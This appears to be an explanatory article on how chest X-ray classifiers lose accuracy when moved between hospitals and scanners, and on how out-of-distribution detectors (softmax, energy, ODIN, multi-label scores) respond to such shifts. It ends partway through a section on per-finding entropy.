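# Detecting hospital and scanner changes in chest X-ray classifiers

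## What changes when a chest X-ray classifier moves to another hospital?

A chest X-ray classifier takes a chest radiograph and outputs, for each finding on a fixed list, the probability that it is present. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of images, often from a single hospital. They tend to lose accuracy, without any error message, at another hospital, where the machines, patients and radiologists' habits differ. Researchers have therefore proposed out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which compute a score for each image, usually from the classifier itself, and flag images that look unlike the training data. Whether the scores respond to a change of hospital or scanner, and whether they do so before accuracy falls, depends a good deal on what has changed.

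### From image to findings

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built a typical classifier in *CheXpert*. Their network takes one image, shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels, and outputs a probability for each of 14 observations, including pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). If a patient has both a frontal and a side view, the system keeps the higher probability for each observation.

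These probabilities do not compete with one another. A program that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses normally ends in a softmax, a function that makes the class probabilities add up to one, because each photograph belongs to one class. A patient can have pneumonia and an effusion together, or neither. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, accordingly wrote the label of each image as a row of zeros and ones, one per disease, in which a row of zeros means "normal". Training then treats every finding as its own yes-or-no problem. If $y_k$ is 1 when finding $k$ is present and 0 when it is absent, and $p_k$ is the predicted probability, training reduces the sum

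$$L = -\sum_k \left[\, y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k) \,\right]$$

over the training images. A cut-off for each finding later turns $p_k$ into a yes or a no. This has an awkward consequence for confidence scores. The usual one for photographs is the largest class probability, and it has no obvious counterpart where a healthy patient ought to receive a low number for every disease.

### Four public datasets

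Much of the research uses four public collections, each from a single institution. ChestX-ray14, an enlarged version of Wang and colleagues' ChestX-ray8, comes from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and CheXpert comes from Stanford Hospital. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes images of emergency department patients in Boston. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) describes a Spanish collection.

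| Dataset | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 (given for ChestX-ray8) | 112,120 | 30,805 | Wang and colleagues; Johnson and colleagues |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | Irvin and colleagues |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 | Johnson and colleagues |
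| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante | 2009–2017 | 160,868 | 67,625 | Bustos and colleagues |

Software extracted the labels for most of these images from radiologists' reports, and the software differed between datasets. Wang and colleagues searched the NIH reports for disease names and discarded negated or uncertain mentions. Irvin and colleagues wrote a rule-based labeller that searches the summary section of a Stanford report and marks each finding as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Johnson and colleagues ran the same labeller and a second one, NegBio, on the Boston reports. For PadChest, physicians labelled 27,593 reports by hand, and Bustos and colleagues trained a neural network on those reports to label the other 82,338.

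The text-mined labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert contain many errors. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each dataset. Each radiologist agreed with between 49% and 59% of the labels in each set. For pneumonia in CheXpert, one agreed with 35% of the labels and the other with 15%. The sample had equal numbers of images from six classes, so these figures are not error rates for the full datasets, and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about one image in five. Still, at least one of them disputed the labels of 70 CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases. Accuracy on these datasets therefore measures agreement with a text-mining tool, and label errors may account for part of any drop in accuracy between hospitals.

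### One patient, two hospitals

Suppose a 70-year-old man has pneumonia and some fluid around one lung. At the first hospital, he stands with his chest against the detector of a fixed machine, and the beam passes through him from back to front. This is a posteroanterior (PA) view. At the second hospital, he is too weak to stand, so staff bring a mobile machine to his bed and take an anteroposterior (AP) view, from front to back. His heart is now farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Bustos and colleagues warn that a classifier with few AP images in its training data can mistake this for cardiomegaly. The fluid also looks different. It collects at the bottom of the chest with a curved upper edge when he stands, but spreads out when he lies down, making that whole side of the image hazier and whiter.

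Even if the same patient were X-rayed at both hospitals, the pixels would differ. *RadEdit* (2023) lists resolution, contrast, positioning and image markings among the features that vary with scanner and protocol. Scanners may also vary within one hospital. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues report in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) that PadChest mixes images from two makes of scanner, in a ratio of about 60 to 40. Later processing adds more differences. Johnson and colleagues stretched the contrast of each Boston image until all grey levels occurred about equally often, whereas Wang and colleagues used the display settings stored in the image file. Some scanners also write text on the image, such as the orientation or the time of capture.

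Patients also differ between hospitals. In the PA images that Rafferty and Rajan compared, people over 65 made up 12% of ChestX-ray14 and 63% of PadChest, and men made up 66% of CheXpert and 47% of PadChest. Disease frequencies differ just as widely. According to the datasets' creators, pleural effusion appears in about 40% of CheXpert studies, 23% of MIMIC-CXR studies, 12% of ChestX-ray14 images and 8% of PadChest studies.

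Some of that spread comes from labelling rules. The phrase "cannot exclude pneumothorax" expresses doubt, but Irvin and colleagues found that a simple rule for the word "exclude" labels it as negative, so they added a step to catch it. Developers must then decide how to treat uncertain labels. In CheXpert, 2.4% of studies have a positive label for pneumonia and 8.3% have an uncertain one. For the same images, the pneumonia frequency in training is therefore 2.4% if developers count uncertain labels as absent and 10.8% if they count them as present.

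### The same changes as probabilities

Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its labels. $P(x)$ describes how often each kind of image turns up, $P(y)$ how often each finding does, and $P(y|x)$ how likely the findings are given the image, which is the quantity a classifier estimates. The full distribution splits in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y|x)\,P(x) = P(x|y)\,P(y)$$

A distribution shift is any difference in $P(x,y)$ between the training data and the data the model now receives. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) classify these shifts by cause, and much of the later literature uses their terms.

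**Acquisition shift** is a change in how images look caused by a different scanner, protocol or image processing. It alters $P(x)$, as does a different mix of ages or sexes. In the ideal case, acquisition shift leaves $P(y|x)$ fixed, which *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) and many others call covariate shift. This case is probably rare, since a scanner that blurs fine detail also removes some of the evidence for a diagnosis.

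**Prevalence shift** is a change in $P(y)$, how common each disease is among the patients imaged. The usual definition holds $P(x|y)$ fixed, so pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals but is more common at one than the other. $P(y|x)$ must then change as well. Suppose a shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If 20% of patients at the first hospital have pneumonia, the odds before looking at the X-ray are 1 to 4. The shadow multiplies those odds by four, so the probability becomes 50%. If only 5% of patients at the second hospital have pneumonia, the same shadow means a probability of about 17%, but a classifier from the first hospital will still output 50%.

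Roschewitz and colleagues define it differently, with $P(y|x)$ held fixed, but the arithmetic above shows that $P(y|x)$ and $P(x|y)$ cannot both stay fixed. Which of the two can be held fixed depends on what the label is. A disease causes the appearance of an image, so when the label is a confirmed diagnosis, it is natural to hold $P(x|y)$ fixed. A label from a radiology report depends partly on the image, which the radiologist looked at, and partly on blood tests and other information. Castro and colleagues single out such labels as a case where the direction of causation is hard to determine, and most labels in the four datasets are of this kind.

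A change in labelling rules alters $P(y|x)$ but can leave $P(x)$ unchanged. In that case, no score computed from the images alone can detect the change.

**Site shift** combines all the changes that come with a move to another hospital, including changes in scanners, patients and disease frequency. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) treats the step from CheXpert to ChestX-ray14 as a change of both technology and population. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that new image characteristics can shift a classifier's outputs in much the same way as a new disease frequency does. The cause matters because rescaling the outputs often corrects for a change in disease frequency alone, but may make matters worse if the scanner caused the shift.

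### Near and far shifts

In a far shift, the input is obviously the wrong kind of image, such as a hand X-ray or a holiday photograph. In a near shift, the body part, view and diagnostic task stay the same, and only the site, scanner or population changes. A switch from PA to AP views falls between the two. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) divides shifts into three groups: the wrong type of image, an unseen disease, and a changed view, quality, processing or patient group. It notes that other papers have called these "far OOD", "near OOD" and "domain shift", respectively. In those papers, "near" can therefore mean a new disease at the old hospital.

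The distinction affects how useful a flag is. A chest X-ray classifier's diagnosis of a hand X-ray is meaningless, so staff can reject the image without further thought. But a chest X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner keeps most of the information the classifier needs, and the prediction may well be right.

A network can still tell similar datasets apart. Rafferty and Rajan trained one to identify which of the four datasets an image came from, using only PA views. It was right for 90% of CheXpert images and at least 99.9% of images from each of the other datasets, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. But that network was trained on labelled examples from all four sources. A detector at a working hospital normally has only the training hospital's images to learn from, which makes the task much harder.

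### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each image a score, with higher scores for more unusual images, and flags every image that scores above a threshold. Suppose four images from the training hospital score 1, 2, 4 and 7, and four from a new hospital score 3, 5, 6 and 8. With a threshold of 4.5, the detector correctly flags three of the four new images but wrongly flags one of the four from the training hospital, a false alarm rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false alarm, but the detector then flags only one new image.

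The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here an image from the new hospital, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The example has 16 pairs of one new and one familiar image. The new image scores higher in 12 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

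A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a department that takes 200 chest X-rays a day gets about ten flags a day even when nothing has changed.

Researchers also use AUROC to evaluate diagnosis, with patients who have the disease as the positive cases. Irvin and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.93 for pleural effusion, which measures how well their classifier ranks patients with effusion above those without it, not how well a shift can be detected.

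### Unusual image, changed output, wrong prediction

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the image distribution has changed, whether that change has affected the classifier's output, and whether the classifier has become less accurate.

The images can change without changing the classifier's outputs. For example, a new text marker in the corner of every image changes the image distribution but may leave every predicted probability the same. Roschewitz and colleagues varied the proportion of women among chest X-ray test images and compared a pneumonia classifier's outputs before and after. A statistical test on those outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes. Outputs can also change when the classifier is working correctly, as in a winter with more pneumonia, when the average predicted probability of pneumonia should rise.

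A classifier can also make errors on ordinary images. For example, early pneumonia behind the heart is easy to miss on an ordinary radiograph from the training hospital. Failure detection means identifying wrong predictions, whether or not the image is unusual. A wrong prediction that the confidence score does not flag is called a silent failure. Low confidence does not show which problem is present. As Hong and colleagues note, confidence may be low because a familiar kind of image is hard to read or because the image is of an unfamiliar kind.

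A hospital can monitor images and outputs from the first day, but it cannot measure accuracy right away because images in clinical use arrive without true labels. Castro and colleagues call performance in clinical use difficult or impossible to assess. Until someone establishes the correct diagnoses, the hospital can only infer a loss of accuracy from changes in the images or outputs.

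## How much accuracy is lost at a new hospital?

Researchers with labelled images from several hospitals can measure the loss of accuracy retrospectively. They train a classifier on one hospital's images, then test it on held-back patients from that hospital and on images from another. The difference between the two results is the loss that a detector would need to warn about. Published results range from no loss to a classifier missing every case of pneumonia, and much of this variation comes from how researchers measured the loss.

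### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) made what they believed was the first such comparison in radiology. They collected 158,323 chest radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University network. They trained a DenseNet-121, a network common in chest X-ray research, on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both.

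The NIH classifier's diagnostic AUROC for pneumonia fell from 0.750 on new NIH patients to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai classifier fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at the NIH, and the classifier trained on both fell from 0.931 on the pooled images to 0.815 in Indiana. All three losses were statistically significant. Zech and colleagues found no significant loss when they tested the two single-hospital classifiers on the Indiana images, but only 39 of those images had pneumonia. The NIH classifier's 95% confidence interval in Indiana was 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with either a loss of about 0.1 or a small gain.

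The 0.931 is misleading because the same classifier scored 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, about as well as the classifiers trained at one hospital. It did better on the pooled images because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images. About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the pool came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the other images came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without considering the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

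A network can only use such a rule if it can recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own. Within Mount Sinai, another network separated portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards without error. The two departments turned out to use scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a classifier trained at a single hospital could predict pneumonia partly by recognising the department.

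To test whether classifiers use such differences, the team drew 10,000 patients from each of the two large hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the two Indiana confidence intervals overlap. Part of the apparent loss at a new hospital therefore comes from an inflated score at the original one.

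### Sixteen pairings of four datasets

In *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019) trained one DenseNet-121 on each of the four public datasets and tested every classifier on all four, using only frontal views. The table shows the mean diagnostic AUROC over seven findings and the label "no finding".

| Trained on | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on PadChest |
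|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.834 | 0.682 | 0.741 | 0.793 |
| CheXpert | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.786 | 0.816 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.801 | 0.763 | 0.828 | 0.823 |
| PadChest | 0.729 | 0.676 | 0.714 | 0.830 |

Pooch and colleagues report that a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14 loses 0.12 on CheXpert, 0.08 on MIMIC-CXR (nearer 0.09 from their table) and 0.04 on PadChest, compared with a classifier trained at the receiving hospital. A hospital that buys a classifier is more likely to compare the performance it gets with the performance advertised. By that comparison, the losses are 0.15, 0.09 and 0.04. The two losses on CheXpert differ because CheXpert is a hard test even for a classifier trained on it, which reaches only 0.804.

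The losses also depend on direction. The loss is 0.15 when moving from ChestX-ray14 to CheXpert and 0.01 when moving the other way, so a symmetric measure of how different two image collections are can't predict both correctly. Each move is a full site shift, so none of the figures isolates the loss from a new scanner.

Rafferty and Rajan repeated the exercise in 2025 with seven network designs and found far larger losses. Their DenseNet-161 trained on MIMIC-CXR fell from an AUROC of 0.879 on that dataset to 0.501 on CheXpert, which is chance. The change of hospital probably doesn't explain all of this drop, because the same software labelled both datasets and Pooch and colleagues got 0.763 for the same move with a similar network. The results also varied widely between designs. Among classifiers trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, the AUROC ranged from 0.543 to 0.880, and the best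 of them did better on PadChest than on CheXpert. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the network design, but that is hard to reconcile with a spread of 0.34 within one pair. They trained on much smaller selections (roughly 14,000 to 36,000 images per dataset) and ran each design with one random seed, so their study is better evidence that losses can be severe and erratic than of their usual size.

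Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found more moderate losses in a broader test, *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*. They ran ten published classifiers on seven public datasets and on five hospital collections from China, Japan and Germany that none of the classifiers had seen in training. With each classifier set to catch 95% of the images with a finding, they measured specificity, the share of images without the finding that it correctly clears. Most classifiers had lower specificity on the hospital collections. The drop was 0.15 for a DenseNet, and 0.13 and 0.09 for MAVL and MedKLIP, two models trained on images together with text. These three therefore wrongly flagged 9 to 15 more of every 100 images without the finding. Not all of the drop is due to unfamiliar data, because the two groups of datasets also differ in their patients and in the findings they cover. Overall,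 even the best classifiers cleared only about 37% of the images without the finding.

### How much of the loss comes from the labels?

In Pooch and colleagues' table, classifiers trained on CheXpert do fairly well on MIMIC-CXR images, and vice versa. This may be because the two datasets were labelled with the same software or because their images have similar pixel brightness, but the table doesn't show which.

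Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that labels are the main problem. They trained networks on the same four datasets and compared the results for each finding. Cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) transferred well. Pneumonia transferred poorly, both when the NIH network was tested on other datasets and when the other networks were tested on NIH images. They reason that if only the images had changed, they would not expect more than half of the findings to transfer well while the rest varied so much.

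That argument is weaker than it looks. A large effusion may survive a change of contrast that hides a faint pneumonia, so uneven transfer is also what one might expect from a change in the images. The relabelling evidence is more direct. Other groups had relabelled some of the NIH images, and Cohen and colleagues compared the new labels with the old using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}(FP + FN)}$$

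Here $TP$ counts the images labeled positive in both sets, and $FP$ and $FN$ count those labeled positive in only one set or the other. The score is 1 when the two sets agree perfectly. For pneumonia it was as low as 0.10, so no classifier could match both sets of labels.

Simple arithmetic shows how far bad labels can lower a measured AUROC. Suppose a classifier's true AUROC is $A$, a share $\alpha$ of the images labelled positive are really negative, and a share $\beta$ of those labelled negative are really positive. If the label errors are random, the measured AUROC is

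$$A_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1 - \alpha - \beta)$$

Label errors alone can make a classifier appear less accurate at a second hospital. Suppose its true AUROC is 0.90 at both hospitals, and 5% of the negative labels are wrong at both. If 10% of the positive labels are wrong at the first hospital and 30% at the second, the measured AUROCs are 0.84 and 0.76, an apparent loss of 0.08. Real label errors are not random, since they are more common on unclear images, so the formula is only a guide to the possible size of the effect.

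The Veterans Affairs study comes close to measuring this loss directly. Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, applied a DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC-CXR to 259,361 images from veterans treated as outpatients in Boston, 93% of them men. They labelled the veterans' reports twice, once with the rule-based CheXpert labeller and once with CheXbert, a neural network built for the same task. For the same X-rays and classifier, the diagnostic AUROC for cardiomegaly was 0.753 with the CheXpert labels and 0.862 with the CheXbert labels. For pneumonia it was 0.683 and 0.755, respectively.

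For comparison, the score for cardiomegaly was 0.040 lower on the veterans than on the MIMIC-CXR test patients. Changing the labeller changed the score by 0.109, nearly three times as much. Labelling could therefore account for that whole loss, but the ratio may not hold for other findings or hospitals.

### Two months at a hospital in Vietnam

All of these studies used stored images, but Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, connected a classifier to the image archive of Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam and ran it unchanged for the last two months of 2020. The classifier had been trained to separate normal from abnormal X-rays on 38,065 images from other Vietnamese hospitals. Its F1 score fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 at Phu Tho, measured against the radiologists' reports on 6,285 examinations.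 It missed about 550 of the 1,756 abnormal examinations.

The classifier's F1 score fell from 0.831 on the development test set to 0.653 at Phu Tho, but F1 depends partly on how common abnormal images are. At Phu Tho, the classifier correctly labeled 68.6% of abnormal examinations and 83.9% of normal ones. Abnormal images made up 27.9% of the examinations there and 48.4% of the training set. If the share at Phu Tho had also been 48.4%, the same two rates would have given an F1 score of about 0.74. So if the development test set had a similar mix to the training set, roughly half of the fall came from the lower share of abnormal images at Phu Tho, not from less accurate classification.

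The rest has several possible causes. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that many of the missed cases had rib or collarbone fractures, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training images. The definition of "abnormal" also changed. Radiologists had labelled the training images by looking at them, whereas at Phu Tho a report counted as normal only if it contained a stock phrase for each of four regions of the chest. If a radiologist described a healthy chest in other words, the image would have been labelled abnormal, and the classifier would have been marked wrong for calling it normal.

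### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a classifier in use also needs a cut-off. Suppose three healthy children score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three with pneumonia score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with the cut-off at 0.5. At a new hospital the images have less contrast and every score halves. The children with pneumonia still score higher than the healthy ones, so the AUROC is still 1. But the classifier misses all three because their scores are now 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, below the cut-off.

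Many studies cannot detect this kind of failure because they adjust the cut-off to the new data. Zech and colleagues reset it at each hospital to catch 95% of cases, and Cohen and colleagues adjusted theirs to each test set. Both had good reasons, but a hospital that has just installed a classifier has no local labels to use for this.

Nazim-E-Alam (2026), in *Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries*, tested a pneumonia classifier on images from two new countries without changing its cut-off. The classifier, an ensemble of three networks, was trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou in China, where it had an AUROC of 0.976 and detected 95.1% of cases. It still ranked images far better than chance in the new countries, with an AUROC of 0.798 on 3,257 images from Bangladesh and 0.742 on 1,077 from Vietnam. But at the Guangzhou cut-off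 it detected only 6.2% of the pneumonia cases in Bangladesh and none in Vietnam.

The cut-off was extreme. PYCAD's *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, a software company's summary of the study, reports it as 0.9999728, the strictest value that still caught at least 90% of cases in the Guangzhou tuning images. A more lenient cut-off, also chosen on Guangzhou images, caught 69.0% of cases in Bangladesh and 15.9% in Vietnam, so the strict cut-off made the failure much worse but did not cause all of it.

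To adjust the classifier to local data, Nazim-E-Alam applied Platt recalibration with 163 labelled images from Bangladesh. This method passes every score through a fitted S-shaped curve without changing the ranking. Sensitivity on the remaining images rose to 88.3%, but specificity was only 47.9%, and the classifier flagged 78.5% of the children. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test images showed pneumonia. In an ordinary clinic, where far fewer children have it, most of the flags would be false.

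A fixed cut-off can also fail in the opposite direction, by flagging too many people. Rafferty and Rajan's ResNet-101, trained on ChestX-ray14, ranked images almost as well on PadChest (AUROC 0.895) as on ChestX-ray14 (0.913). But at the original cut-offs its specificity dropped from 84% to 9%, so it flagged almost everybody. Their results are erratic, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but most of their dataset pairings show the same high sensitivity and very low specificity.

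### Moves that cost little or nothing

Some classifiers lose little accuracy at a new hospital. In the Veterans Affairs study, the classifier did significantly worse among veterans than among the MIMIC-CXR test patients on only two of 14 labels, despite the change from hospital inpatients to mostly male outpatients. The AUROC for pleural effusion rose from 0.894 to 0.920. However, the MIMIC-CXR test set had only 293 patients, so the study may have missed some real losses. The AUROC for fracture fell by 0.095, but the drop was not statistically significant.

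The classifier that Pooch and colleagues trained on CheXpert scored slightly higher on PadChest than on CheXpert, and the one they trained on MIMIC-CXR scored only 0.005 lower on PadChest than on MIMIC-CXR. *CheXpedition* (2020) reports that existing chest X-ray models matched or beat the average radiologist on images from another institution. This result is reassuring about the models' usefulness, but a model can lose accuracy and still match a radiologist.

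In all of these cases the images had changed, so an alarm would have correctly signaled a change. But the classifier was still working, so for the hospital it would have been a false alarm, and a harmful one if staff had switched the classifier off.

The loss of accuracy also differs between findings on the same X-ray. Among the veterans, the network's AUROC for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened shadow of the heart and the structures around it) fell from 0.727 to 0.519, close to chance, but the network still detected effusions as well as before. If a detector gives each image a single score, staff cannot tell from that score which of the 14 outputs to stop trusting.

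## How do softmax, ensemble and feature-distance detectors work?

A detector can use a classifier's outputs or the numbers its inner layers produce. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, call these detectors confidence-based and feature-based. If a new scanner leaves every output unchanged, confidence scores stay the same, but a feature-distance score may still rise. Confidence scores therefore help show whether a shift has affected the outputs, and feature-distance scores help show whether the images have changed, but neither measures accuracy.

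### Scores from a softmax

The last layer of a network produces one raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax turns the logits $f_k$ into class probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The oldest score is the **maximum class probability**, $\max_k p_k$, and a low value triggers the flag. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it for catching both wrong predictions and unfamiliar images. It can detect unfamiliar images if their maximum probabilities are lower than those of familiar images, even if they are still high. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the maximum probability averaged 91%, which was still lower than for most real digits.

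**Entropy** uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share, so the detector flags images with high entropy. This relies on the same assumption as the maximum probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a score closely related to entropy and got similar results to those from the maximum probability.

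The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards information about their overall level. Suppose a familiar image has logits of 10, 6 and 5, and an image from a new scanner has logits of 6, 2 and 1. The differences are the same, so both images get a maximum probability of 0.976. The **maximum logit**, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) recommend in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, separates them, with values of 10 and 6. They preferred it mainly because a softmax spreads probability over similar classes, so a classifier with hundreds of classes can give an ordinary image a low maximum probability.

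The **energy score** combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$$

In the example, the energy is −10.02 for the familiar image and −6.02 for the other. A high energy, meaning one closer to zero here, triggers the flag. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how it relates to the maximum probability:

$$\log \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_k f_k$$

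Familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so the two terms on the right partly cancel. In the example they cancel completely. In a real case from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar one had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

The maximum logit and the energy detect a shift only if familiar images produce larger logits than shifted ones. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training images, but training does not directly reward low energy, because adding the same number to every logit of an image changes its energy without changing its softmax probabilities or the training loss. Some classes also have higher logits than others whatever the image shows. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit on familiar images before computing the energy.

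### ODIN: temperature and a small nudge

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) present a method called ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They make two changes to the maximum-probability method to try to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

The first change is to divide every logit by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

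$$S_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}$$

Suppose a classifier knows dogs, cats and trucks. It gives a familiar photograph of a dog logits of 10 for dog, 6 for cat and 0 for truck, and it gives an unfamiliar image logits of 8, 3 and 3. At temperature $T=1$, the unfamiliar image has the higher maximum probability, 0.987 against 0.982. At $T=10$, the dog has the higher one, 0.49 against 0.45. At a high temperature, the maximum probability depends mostly on the average gap between the top logit and the rest, which is 7 for the dog and 5 for the unfamiliar image. Liang and colleagues found that this average gap tends to be larger for familiar images.

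ODIN also alters the image. It shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the top probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_k S_k(x;T)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how strongly each pixel affects the score. For small $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the score rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Suppose a familiar image and an unfamiliar one both score 0.60, with sums of 200 and 50. With $\varepsilon = 0.002$, their scores rise to about 0.90 and 0.66. ODIN relies on the same nudge raising confidence more on familiar images.

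In a two-class network, the softmax score depends only on the gap between the two logits, so temperature cannot change the order of the scores, but it can make a threshold easier to set. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Berger, Paschali and colleagues, 2021) applied ODIN to a two-class chest X-ray classifier. After ODIN's input perturbation, all predictions had very high confidence at $T=1$, which made it hard to set a threshold. A temperature of 5 spread them out again.

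### When a healthy chest looks unfamiliar

Most chest X-ray classifiers have no softmax. A sigmoid function converts each finding's logit to a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f_k}}$$

A detector that flags images with a low maximum probability can wrongly flag healthy patients. If the classifier gives a healthy chest X-ray a 3% probability for each of 14 findings, the prediction is confident and correct, but the maximum is only 3%. Applying a softmax to the logits does not help, because 14 equal logits become 14 probabilities of about 7%, a uniform distribution that indicates complete uncertainty.

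Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues note that the maximum softmax probability does not naturally apply to multi-label classifiers, and they use the maximum logit instead. But the sigmoid always rises with the logit, so the maximum logit ranks images in the same order as the maximum sigmoid probability, and the healthy chest is still ranked the most unfamiliar.

Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, adapted the energy score to sigmoid outputs. They compute an energy for each label and either take the largest (MaxEnergy) or add them all up (JointEnergy):

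$$\text{JointEnergy}(x) = \sum_k \log\left(1+e^{f_k}\right)$$

A low score flags the image. MaxEnergy ranks images in the same order as the maximum logit, and the two had identical AUROCs for shift detection in tests on photographs. JointEnergy differs because several confident labels raise its score more than one does. This suits photographs, because a familiar scene often contains several known objects.

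It suits chest X-rays less well. Since $1-p_k = 1/(1+e^{f_k})$, the formula is the same as

$$\text{JointEnergy}(x) = -\log \prod_k (1-p_k)$$

If the findings were independent, the product would be the predicted probability that the patient has none of them. JointEnergy is therefore low when the patient is probably healthy. The healthy chest above scores 0.43, and a patient with three findings at 90% and the rest at 3% scores 7.24. A knee X-ray that gets 3% for every finding also scores 0.43, the same as the healthy chest, so no threshold can separate the two. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues count an image as out-of-distribution if it contains none of the known labels, which includes a healthy chest.

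One remedy is to add a "no finding" output, which should be high for a healthy chest and low for a knee. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023) added this as a fifteenth output in *A knee cannot have lung disease*. They also trained the network on images other than chest X-rays, with every target output set to zero. Their detector accepts an image if at least one output exceeds its own threshold. This method requires retraining and examples of unusual images. It is designed to detect far shifts, such as knee X-rays, and would probably accept a chest X-ray from a new scanner.

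Another remedy is to measure certainty separately for each finding, so that a confident "no" counts as much as a confident "yes". For a single finding, the entropy is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

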